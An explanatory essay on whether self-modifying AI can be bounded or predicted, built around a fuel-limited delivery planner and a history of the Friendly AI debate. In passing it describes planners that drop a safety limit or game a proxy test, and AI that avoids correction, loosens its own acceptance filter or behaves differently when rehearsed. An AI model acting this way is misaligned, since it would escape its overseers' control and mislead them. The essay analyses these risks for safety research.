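# Whether the Behaviour of Self-Modifying AI Can Be Bounded or Predicted

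## What counts as self-modification, and what a bound or a prediction would be

Self-modification, in artificial intelligence, is a change that a system makes to its own code, parameters, goals or learning process. Much of it is old and unremarkable. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing what they do. The worrying kind dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one again. After enough rounds, the running program may share very little with the one its designers examined. For decades this was a thought experiment, and the work on Friendly AI (AI whose goals are good for people and stay so as it improves itself) developed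 around it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that companies now openly pursue recursive self-improvement.

What anyone can know about a self-modifying AI before it changes depends on what "change" and "know" mean, and neither is obvious. Conitzer describes a workshop in October 2026 where his group had to list the conditions for going ahead with self-improving AI. The group soon found that it had to be clearer about what "self-improving AI" covered.

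### A delivery planner with a fuel limit

One example will serve throughout. A firm runs twenty vans, and each night a program reads the next day's orders and issues routes. The program may rewrite its planner, the part that searches for routes, whenever it finds a better method. Its one rule is that the fleet must never burn more than 400 litres of fuel in a day.

The program is an agent, meaning something that takes in information and picks actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent by its policy, a rule that takes the whole history of the agent's actions and observations and returns the next action. A utility function gives each history a number, higher for better; the planner's might count parcels that arrive on time. Since the traffic is uncertain, the agent chooses by expected utility, the average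 of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the motorway route delivers 100 parcels on time with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, so the agent chooses it over a back-road route that is certain to deliver 92.

The fuel limit is different because it must hold whatever the score. If the firm wrote it into the utility function, say by subtracting one parcel for every litre over 400, the agent would choose a plan that went twenty litres over to save fifty parcels from being late, since that plan would score thirty parcels higher.

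### What a system can change

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a language model that writes its own training data and instructions for training on it. This training permanently changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers a model learns when it is trained.

Changing the code around a model could also count as self-modification. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze the language model and let their agents edit the Python program around it, including the part that proposes the edits.

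A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into new parameters, and designers usually choose it once. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) made a network whose parameters keep rewriting all of themselves while it runs, so it also learns how to learn.

The standard example of an agent modifying its own goals is hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. Typing a particular string instead of a move resets the agent's utility function to a constant 1. Every position then has maximum utility, so the agent no longer has a reason to play well.

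Changes to hardware also count as self-modification, even when they are accidental. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because it will follow a different policy from then on. Omohundro (2008) listed a system's physical structure alongside its software as something it might alter, and argued that such acts matter more than ordinary ones because their effects last.

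These categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues point out that for any policy there is a utility function that gives the highest score exactly when the agent does what that policy dictates, so a change of code can always be described as a change of goals. Sorting changes by what they modify helps an engineer know where to look, but it doesn't help much in judging which changes are dangerous.

A successor is the system that results from a change, or a new system that the first one builds. The term covers both because it makes no difference to the firm whether the program edits its planner in place or writes a new one and deletes the old. Recursive self-improvement is the special case in which the change makes the system better at making further improvements, so that, in Yampolskiy's phrase, it "gets better at getting better". On his account, engineering a faster kind of memory qualifies,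 but buying more memory doesn't. A program that works on itself doesn't necessarily qualify either. If a program that speeds up other programs receives its own source code as input, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds a stricter condition. Every system in a line must help to build the next one, and each step must take less effort than the last for a similar gain, or bring a bigger gain for the same effort.

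In his article, Conitzer leaves open whether a process still counts as self-modification when people do or approve some of the steps. He thinks AI already speeds up the making of the next model while people do the rest. He worries that people may stop understanding what they approve, and carry on because the AI argues that doing so is safe.

### Is all learning self-modification?

A spam filter adjusts its parameters after every message, so it modifies itself under the definition above, as does nearly every learning program in use. If the definition is that broad, it is hard to see why self-modification needs its own theory.

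Everitt and colleagues deny that such programs count as self-modifying. Their examples are Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods for learning from reward. Both keep revising which action they take in each situation, but each is a single policy throughout, because the designers fixed at the outset how any possible history would change the choices. By the same reasoning, the delivery program that learns to avoid Mill Road on Fridays, when traffic there is slow, is still following its original rule.

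This argument proves too much, because it also applies to a program that rewrites its own source code. If the program uses no randomness, its original text and history determine every rewrite, and running the first version again on the same inputs would produce the same changes. By this standard, nothing ever modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem with a model in which every action has two parts, what the agent does in the world and which policy it will use next, so a change of policy counts as an event. This is a sensible way to build a model, but the modeller must still decide where the policy ends and its memory begins.

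*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) draws the line in a better place. Classical learning theory lets parameters adapt inside a mechanism that the theorist specifies beforehand: the update rule, the family of functions the learner can represent, the architecture, the computing substrate, and the filter that selects and approves changes. The paper defines self-modification as a change to any of these. This definition is practical because the usual guarantees assume these items, so when a system changes one, somebody has to show that the guarantee still holds.

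The most important part of a self-modifying system to watch is the filter that decides which changes to accept. If no change can alter the filter, whatever the designers learned about it at the start remains true after a thousand versions. If a change can alter it, one bad acceptance may loosen the standard for every later change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It separates improvement within a single task, which does not persist, from changes that a system carries forward, and separates both from changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. One of the risks it lists is evaluator drift, in which a system may revise its filter using outputs that the same filter selected, so that each round can deepen the filter's blind spots.

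This test divides changes differently from the categories described earlier. Parameter training alone can alter the judge, as when a language model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades, while extensive code editing can leave the judge unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, where an agent may rewrite a training script, including the architecture and optimiser, but not the evaluation protocol. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents, despite their freedom, also worked under a fixed evaluation protocol and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing which version to build on.

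Gong and colleagues note that a fixed evaluator also distorts selection if it is biased. But its bias doesn't change, so the designers can look for it before they switch the system on.

### Actions, outcomes, invariants and probabilities

Suppose the firm wants some assurance before it lets the program rewrite its planner. It could ask for a prediction of the exact actions, such as that next Tuesday, given these orders, van 7 will go from the depot to the hospital and then to Mill Road. Making that prediction would require the new planner or something equally good at finding routes. If the new planner is better because it finds routes nobody had thought of, the firm can't get this prediction in advance.

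A prediction could instead be about outcomes, for example that the parcels will arrive by six o'clock and at a lower cost than under the old planner. Someone could have good grounds for believing this without being able to predict any turn on the route.

A bound could also be an invariant, a property that holds before a change and still holds after every permitted change. For the fuel limit, the invariant is that no planner produced by any series of permitted rewrites ever issues routes that need more than 400 litres. The argument for an invariant runs by induction. The original planner stays within the limit, and every permitted change to a planner that stays within the limit produces another that does, so version 1,000 stays within it too. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that every permitted change preserves the limit.

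A simple way to get that step is to place a small routine outside the planner, where the planner cannot edit it, that adds up the fuel for the proposed routes and blocks any list above 400 litres. It then hardly matters how the planner changes. Yampolskiy asks whether every self-improving system needs such unchanging segments, for its goals or its verification module, and compares them to the stretches of DNA that many related species share. This method has two weaknesses. The planner might still alter the fuel estimates that the routine adds up. The routine also limits only estimated fuel use, and no proof about code can establish that a van in a headwind will burn the amount predicted, because that depends on the road and the engine.

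Finally, one can ask for a limit on the probability of a violation, such as a chance below one in a thousand that the fleet exceeds 400 litres on any day of the coming year. The limit must specify a period, because one in a thousand per year is very different from one in a thousand per rewrite. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this general type for prediction errors. Their rule accepts a change only if it improves results on held-out data by a set margin and keeps the complexity of what the learner can represent under a cap. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate. The proof assumes independent data from a source that does not change, which would no longer hold for the delivery firm if it opened a new depot or if there were a rail strike.

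Predictions are about actions and outcomes. Invariants and caps on the probability of a violation are bounds. Knowing one doesn't mean we know the other. A planner that leaves all twenty vans in the depot stays within the fuel limit, while a planner whose delivery times can be forecast to the minute might exceed the limit every December.

### Gates, and the two ways to fail

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat it as a function that takes the current program and the candidate, always halts, and returns yes or no. A gate can be a suite of tests or a second model that reviews the first model's code.

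The strictest gates require a proof. A formal proof system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference, precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. It is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it can prove every true statement expressible in it. Likewise, a gate is sound if it never accepts a bad change, and complete if it never rejects a good one.

People have to decide beforehand what makes a change bad. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, illustrates this with a bank that blocks a traveller's legitimate card payment. The mistake is a failure of completeness if the bank's check exists to stop fraud, but a failure of soundness if it exists to let customers with enough credit pay. The delivery firm's standard is that a change is bad if the resulting planner could ever issue routes above 400 litres. Moser and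 colleagues use a harsher standard, which counts a change as bad unless it makes the program strictly better. A rewrite that keeps the limit but plans worse routes would meet the firm's standard but not theirs.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone, as Meyer and Moser and colleagues both observe. Suppose the program proposes ten rewrites, of which six find shorter routes within the fuel limit and four save time by ignoring fuel. A gate that rejects everything is sound because it lets none of the four through, but it also throws away all six improvements. A gate that accepts everything is complete because it loses none of the six, but it also installs the four planners that ignore fuel, and the first of them removes the limit. A useful gate might accept only rewrites that provably leave the fuel routine and its estimates untouched. Perhaps four of the six improvements qualify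 and none of the bad rewrites do, in which case the gate is sound but incomplete, because it loses two improvements. Such losses matter in practice because people stop using a checker that raises too many false alarms, which Meyer calls the golden rule of program analysis. No gate can be both sound and complete for every possible program, which follows from Rice's theorem on what one program can decide about others.

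Even a gate that works perfectly may be checking the wrong thing. A planner's true score is how good it is by the standard the firm intends. No gate can test a planner on every future day, so it checks a proxy score, some measurable stand-in. Moser and colleagues show with a small construction how far the two scores can diverge. In a delivery version of their example, the gate tries each planner on ten test days and allows ten seconds of computing for each. The original planner solves all ten but always takes eleven seconds, so its proxy score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first rewrite solves one day at once, solves eight too slowly to meet the limit, and fails on the tenth, so its proxy score is 1 and its true score is 9. Each further rewrite makes the same trade. After five rewrites, the planner solves five days at once and fails on the other five, so the proxy score has risen from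 0 to 5 while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate was right to accept every rewrite by the measure it had, but a rerun with a twelve-second limit would have exposed the loss at the first one.

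## How early debates on recursive self-improvement shaped Friendly AI

The delivery firm can rerun its tests and go back to an old planner, but early writers on recursive self-improvement were considering a machine that might leave people unable to do either. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

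The argument shows that the first machine could build a better second one, but an explosion follows only if the gains continue. They might instead shrink to nothing, as they did for the program that sped up its own code.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But this condition covers only the first machine. In an intelligence explosion, the machine that matters may be the thousandth, designed by the 999th, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect that machine to be docile too.

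### A goal system that helps to repair itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He used "Friendly AI" to cover any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, however far beyond that point it went. He thought such an AI might quickly pass the human level, so he ruled out any safeguard that relied on its having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. A delivery firm that protected its AI planner's fuel routine by hiding the file from the planner would break his rule on safeguards, because a better planner might find the file.

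This left the AI's own goals as the safeguard, and they had to survive when it redesigned itself. But Yudkowsky did not want to freeze them. He imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, a book with a better design and an entirely different philosophy. A truly perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, would be smart enough to redesign itself along the lines of the new book. Through any such change, the AI had to keep trying to get right what its programmers meant, even if they had said it badly.

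He illustrated the difference with an imaginary planet where the main political dispute is which side of the road to drive on, though both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. If the programmers give a traffic AI "drive on the left" as its final goal, it will keep to the left even after learning that this kills people, whereas an AI given the goal of preventing accidents will switch sides if the evidence shows that the right is safer.

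Yudkowsky proposed several devices to get this behaviour. The most basic was a goal system open to correction, in which the AI treats its stated goals as an approximation to what the programmers meant. Suppose the delivery firm types 4,000 litres instead of 400. A planner that treats the number as evidence of what the firm wants will accept the correction as better evidence, whereas a planner whose final goal contains the number 4,000 has some reason to avoid being corrected.

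He called the attitude behind this "unity of will". The AI and its programmers count as parts of one effort, so the AI doesn't treat a programmer's intervention as the act of an opponent. Much of the book argues against assuming that an AI would resent its makers, on the grounds that selfishness is an evolved trait that an AI need not have.

In a wisdom tournament, the AI would simulate versions of itself with deliberate faults, check whether they still acted in a Friendly way, and strengthen whatever had failed. The flight recorder was hardware that logged the AI's inputs so that programmers could reconstruct an earlier state and find where a goal had gone wrong.

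A summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, sorts these goal systems by the mistakes they can correct. An ordinary goal system can fix a mistaken subgoal by learning more, as when the planner finds out that Mill Road is slow on Fridays. A seed AI, built to improve itself, can also fix errors in its source code. A "structurally Friendly" system can also fix the programmers' errors about its final goals and the philosophy behind them. The summary also describes a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers ask the AI to put off rapid self-improvement while they catch up.

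Yudkowsky described the parts of an architecture and argued that they should work together, but he had no theorem showing that an AI built this way would keep its goals for a thousand versions. Every repair depends on the AI still wanting to be repaired. If a bad rewrite makes it discount what its programmers tell it, it will also discount the message that would have corrected the problem. Wisdom tournaments only cover faults that somebody thinks to simulate, and a flight recorder helps only if someone can still act on what it shows.

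### From design to proof

Yudkowsky at first thought that nobody could prove an AI correct. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the "young Eliezer Yudkowsky" saying "It's impossible!" about such a proof in one of its epigraphs.

Yudkowsky came to demand much more certainty in late 2002, by his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had built them. He had argued for going ahead without full knowledge, and he now thought those arguments had looked good only because he was ignorant of the dangers. He compared himself to a man about to step on a landmine with excellent reasons for taking the step. He wrote that the only safe policy for someone that ignorant would have been to say, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

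By the end of 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) were talking about a mathematical proof that an AI's primary goal would stay the same as the system evolved. One source for this is a critic, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called the plan interesting but complained that the institute had published no details.

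Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in draft by June 2006, addressed the common objection that a powerful enough AI could rewrite its source code to remove any constraint. He answered that being able to change a goal does not give an AI a motive to change it. Even if he is right, that doesn't make proof unnecessary, since an AI that wants to keep its goals may still make a mistake when it writes its successor, just as programmers who want bug-free code still write bugs. Goertzel and Pitt, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), read Yudkowsky's 2006 work as considering designs that were "provably Friendly", either by mathematics or by very tight verbal argument.

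### The argument for assurance in advance

The case that Yudkowsky and his institute made over these years comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that can improve itself may pull far ahead of people, and of every other AI, in a short time.
2. On the way, it may change itself very many times.
3. If its goals go wrong during this period, people may be unable to put them right.
4. So somebody must have strong grounds, before it starts, for believing that its goals will last through all the changes.

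In 2001, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve rapidly because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, and because an AI can add hardware and work on its own design. Even a small chance of error in each change can add up to a large chance over many changes. People may be unable to correct the resulting system because, if it is more capable than they are and has different goals, it could have both reasons to stop them and the ability to do so.

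The argument moves from premises about what may happen to a conclusion about what somebody must do, and that step depends on the size of the stakes. Nobody demands a proof before letting a delivery planner rewrite itself, because the worst result is a day of late parcels and wasted fuel. When the possible loss is the future of humanity, a modest probability of it may justify waiting. But "strong grounds" need not mean a proof, and the argument doesn't establish that a proof is available. It also doesn't account for what other people will do in the meantime.

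Errors need not accumulate when a system modifies itself many times. Yudkowsky designed his 2001 system so that later versions would repair the mistakes of earlier ones. If this worked, the system's goals would improve over successive versions. Errors accumulate when they damage the repair mechanism, so it is much more important to ensure that this mechanism is sound than that the goals are stated correctly at the start.

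### Could anyone prove it?

In a 2005 critique, Hibbard appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the statement that an AI's goals are stable might be one of them. Hibbard added an argument from the physicist Roger Penrose that any machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human. By this argument, if the AI had to be based on the same system as the proof about it, an AI with provably stable goals would be less capable than a human.

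Neither argument rules out a proof. Gödel's theorem shows that some truths have no proof in a given system, but not that an AI's stability is one of them. Designers can also choose what to build, so they can look for a design whose stability they can prove. As for Penrose, a proof about a program need not limit how the program thinks. A chess program proven never to make an illegal move could still play better chess than the person who wrote the proof. Gödel's work does cause a more specific difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, when an AI relies on proofs to trust a successor that also relies on proofs.

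Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a theorem that looks more threatening. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

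For any predictor, there is a sequence on which it always fails. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor on the digits so far and then printing the opposite of its guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of roughly a million bits or more.

Now suppose a sound proof system could establish that some particular predictor learns all those sequences. A short program could go through every possible proof in order, stop at the first one that establishes this about a predictor, and print that predictor. The program needs little more than the rules of the proof system and the number one million, so it might be ten thousand bits long. It would then describe in ten thousand bits a predictor that has no description much shorter than a million bits.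 This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Very powerful predictors exist, but past some level of complexity no proof in the system can identify one.

In 2016, a commenter on the blog Nintil pointed out that the theorem is about proving that a system is powerful, whereas Friendly AI needs a proof that it is safe. The commenter suggested assuming the AI is powerful and proving only that it is safe if so. In the delivery firm's case, one could prove that the planner never alters its fuel routine without proving that it finds good routes.

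Legg made a more direct attack in a blog post of 15 September 2006, *Unprovability of Friendly AI*. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* says Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Nintil, which had cited the prediction theorem as an analogy, described the blog argument as independent of that theorem and reported that Legg's sketch had turned out not to be solid.

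According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it evolved, not what it could achieve. Hibbard objected that intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so proving that they persist also requires proving that the AI can maintain a constraint on part of the physical world.

Hibbard is right that no proof about a program can guarantee the computer it runs on. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and the fuel limit of 400 could become 912. But a proof about intentions is still more feasible than a proof about achievements, because engineers can duplicate a memory chip, test it and measure how often it fails, which they can't do with the whole future of the world. They could prove that the goals persist as long as the hardware meets its specification, and separately estimate how often it won't. This wouldn't guarantee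 that the goals never change, but it would preserve most of what Yudkowsky wanted.

Ben Goertzel had broader doubts. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and was building OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. In 2010 he published an essay against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will probably bring an involuntary end to the human race. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried the essay on its website.

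Goertzel objected that any proof about a real machine depends on physics, and physicists sometimes revise their best theories. He thought that nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough for a theorem. He also expected that any generally intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be unpredictable at some fundamental level. He thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to build.

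The difficulty of defining the goal seems to me the most serious of these, though it is a different problem from stability.

A proof could guarantee that an AI keeps its initial goal, even if that goal is wrong. The point that physics may be revised is weaker, since bridges and aircraft also depend on revisable physics and people still have good reasons to trust them. Goertzel and Pitt added that a proof of Friendliness would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.

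### Learning good goals instead

In 2001 Hibbard proposed an alternative to relying on proof, which was to build machines that recognise expressions of human happiness and learn whatever behaviour produces more of it over the long term. He envisaged a continuing exchange in which the AI would keep adjusting its behaviour to how people responded.

Yudkowsky's institute answered with the hypothetical example of a machine that fills the universe with tiny smiley faces because they satisfy its test for happiness. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a machine clever enough to take over the world would be able to tell a person from a smiley face. But a machine can distinguish the two and still pursue smiley faces if its training rewarded whatever looked like a smile.

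Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the underlying point with a story whose origin he could not trace. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without. It classifies all 100 correctly, but this doesn't show that it has learned to recognise tanks, because it might have learned 100 special cases. A self-improving AI would keep meeting situations unlike those in its training, and its makers would only then find out what it had learned. Hibbard's continuing exchange would help if people could still correct the machine at that stage, but the argument for assurance in advance gives reasons to doubt that they could.

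In June 2006 Hibbard objected to the criticism of his proposal in the draft chapter on global risk. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that other researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard had published his.

### Would improvement be fast and local?

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the premise of rapid, local improvement in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog. MIRI later published the debate as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for money to build tools that help it build better tools. It plans to keep these tools to itself and outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson argued that investors would be right to doubt the plan, because most useful tools depend on many others that other people make. His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse and deliberately worked on tools to improve his own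 team's work. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his team did not pull far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change the inventors' brains. He argued that an AI could improve the part of itself that does the inventing, so each improvement would help produce the next more directly than it could for people using Engelbart's tools.

The disagreement is about where progress in AI comes from. One system might pull ahead by redesigning itself if most progress comes from a system's own design. But if most of it comes from hardware, data and discoveries that many groups make and share, the others will keep up. A system whose goals had gone wrong would then face rivals of similar ability, and people would have more time to notice. Hanson's argument weakens the case for a proof in advance, but it doesn't show that goals would be stable, since twenty firms' planners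 could improve at the same pace and all lose their fuel limits.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a related doubt in a conversation with the programmer and donor Jaan Tallinn, according to GiveWell's notes (2011). He expected teams of people and computers to surpass human ability in any field, including the study of intelligence, before computers did so alone. Better tools might then make the institute's present safety work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

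Goertzel thought a sudden takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He also rejected the argument that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft paper written in response, argued that human concepts are hard to convey to a machine, so even designers who aim at a friendly mind may fail to build one.

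### Should anyone wait for a proof?

Legg's most practical objection appears in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought Yudkowsky planned to solve Friendliness first and build a powerful AGI only afterwards. Legg expected people who worked without a concrete AGI design to miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than AGI, so anyone who waited for a solution would probably not be the first to build AGI.

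Another commenter answered that arriving sooner helps only if you know your plan leads somewhere good. This is a fair reply to someone who would skip safety work to win a race, but it doesn't address Legg's worry about working without a design. Later developments have supported that worry, because many of the systems that now modify themselves are built around language models, and a theory of agents that reason by formal proof explains little about how training changes a language model's parameters.

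In 2009 Legg argued that the institute was almost certain to fail because it had put its hopes in a single, highly constrained, coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought it should work more like a venture capital company, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. But venture capital works because a failed company costs its investors only money. Backing several teams improves the odds that at least one finds a safe design, but it also gives an unsafe design more chances to appear first. Legg's plan is better only if the institute can recognise an unsafe team in time and stop it.

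Goertzel proposed building early AGIs as artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, studying their ethics along with their abilities, and developing a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the rest. Goertzel and Pitt gave up on guarantees and listed ways to improve the odds of a good outcome, including stable goal hierarchies and slow early self-improvement with plenty of human involvement. They also advised building advanced AGI sooner, before people unconcerned with ethics had the infrastructure to rush its development.

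A believer in the Scary Idea would answer that the experiments might run out of control. Goertzel acknowledged this objection but said he didn't accept its premise. If he is right that development will be gradual, early systems will show many of their faults while people can still fix them. But good behaviour in an artificial toddler is weak evidence of how its thousandth successor will behave, which was the original subject of the dispute.

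*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 critique, points out that even a finished proof might be wrong, and that any working AGI would have to depart a long way from the mathematical ideal. Hibbard wanted designs and proofs published so that many people could look for errors. He accepted that open designs might help malicious people build harmful AIs, but hoped that well-meaning groups would outcompete them.

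Hibbard also asked how a proof about one AI would restrain AIs built by other people. He thought constraints on AI needed the force of government, and that a small group could not stay outside politics. He recalled that in 1977 the US government suppressed the work of George Davida, a computer scientist who had tried to patent an encryption device, and he expected it to take over any small project that came close to true AI. In the table of contents of his 2001 book, Yudkowsky had marked regulation with a minus sign and selective support for particular projects with a plus sign. Hibbard had the better case here, because careless builders can ignore a theorem that would help careful ones build safely.

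### MIRI's research agenda and its end

In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI and concentrated on mathematical research. That October, Yudkowsky discussed strategy with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky argued that concern for safety had to shape an AGI project from the start, because nobody could add it to a finished one.

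By then MIRI had begun work on tiling agents, which approve only successors that share the property for which they themselves were approved. A comment in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* justifies starting there on the grounds that precise statements of a difficulty were rare, and that people would learn more about stable self-modification by trying to prove things about it. According to the comment, it was neither obvious nor certain that work on the Löbian obstacle would bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI.

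*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, covered a wider range of problems. One part dealt with highly reliable agents, including how an agent should model the world it belongs to, how it should make decisions, how confident it should be in mathematical claims it has not proved, and how it should reason about a successor more capable than itself, which the agenda called "Vingean reflection". Other parts dealt with agents that tolerate their designers' errors and with specifying what people value. Proving that an agent's goal would not change, which Hibbard had criticised in 2005, was now one concern among many, and the work on tolerating errors resembled the correctable goal system of 2001.

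Yudkowsky later lost hope in the wider situation, saying in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that there was "no obvious winnable position into which to play the board". In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and put policy and public communication ahead of it. MIRI had concluded that others would build the machines before anyone finished the theory, much as Legg had predicted in 2008, but it had not found a proof that stable self-modification was impossible.

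## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

MIRI's search for a proof would have been hopeless if nobody could foresee anything about a machine more intelligent than themselves. A similar view goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than our own meets the same difficulty, and that it would also arise in history. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, quotes his account.

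LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* is the general claim that once a superintelligence (a system more intelligent than any person) exists, the results will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier technologies were not. The thesis is named after the edge of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing.

### The argument by contradiction

The usual argument for the thesis is short, and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents it as a proof:

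1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. Whoever can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. So no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.

A person who predicts a decision can make the same one only if the prediction arrives in time. A reader's comment on Arbital raises this problem with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone could find the program's exact moves by working through its computations with pencil and paper. But if a program examines a hundred million positions before it moves, and a person needs one second for each, the person will take more than three years to reach the right answer.

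It is also doubtful that this patient person is as intelligent as the machine. Someone who copies out every step need not understand chess any better than a courier who carries the machine's moves to the board. The argument therefore works against predicting a move from one's own understanding of the position, but not against predicting it by running the program.

The delivery firm can easily run the program in advance. It can give the new planner tomorrow's orders tonight, keep the vans in the depot, and read the routes. This predicts the planner's actions exactly, and nobody at the firm has to be good at finding routes. But the prediction covers only the orders used in the rehearsal, and the firm doesn't yet have next March's orders. The rehearsal also doesn't show what will happen when twenty vans follow those routes through real traffic. A much more capable AI might recognise a rehearsal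 and behave differently in it.

The argument is also only that no one could predict *every* decision. A beginner can often see that a strong player will recapture a queen. In a simple, closed game such as noughts and crosses, people already know how to play perfectly, and Arbital accepts that a superhuman player could not surprise anyone there.

The most important gap in the argument is that we can know something about an action without being able to predict it. In the discussion of *nonsentient optimizers*, one commenter argued that if a superintelligent AI doesn't yet know what it will decide, we don't know either, and so can't know that it won't turn the universe into paperclips. Another replied that someone who writes a chess program can probably prove, from the source code, that all its moves will be legal. The proof doesn't require predicting any of the moves. The delivery firm's fuel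 check gives the firm the same kind of knowledge about routes it has never seen.

### A novice against a chess engine

Suppose a novice is playing a strong chess engine, and it is the engine's turn. She is almost certain that she will lose, but she has no idea which of the twenty legal moves the engine will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%. Her probabilities are well calibrated, because one of the twenty moves must happen and she has favoured none of them.

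Arbital shows how odd this is with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities the novice gives to Deep Blue's moves. She therefore gives the same probabilities to either opponent's next move, but she expects the games to go very differently. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should conclude that it has seen something she missed and that her position is worse than she thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should expect to win sooner. Her belief that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing that it selects moves because they lead to a win, not from her beliefs about its individual moves. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could predict the winner from its beliefs about the moves alone, because it could follow every line of play to the end, which no real player can do.

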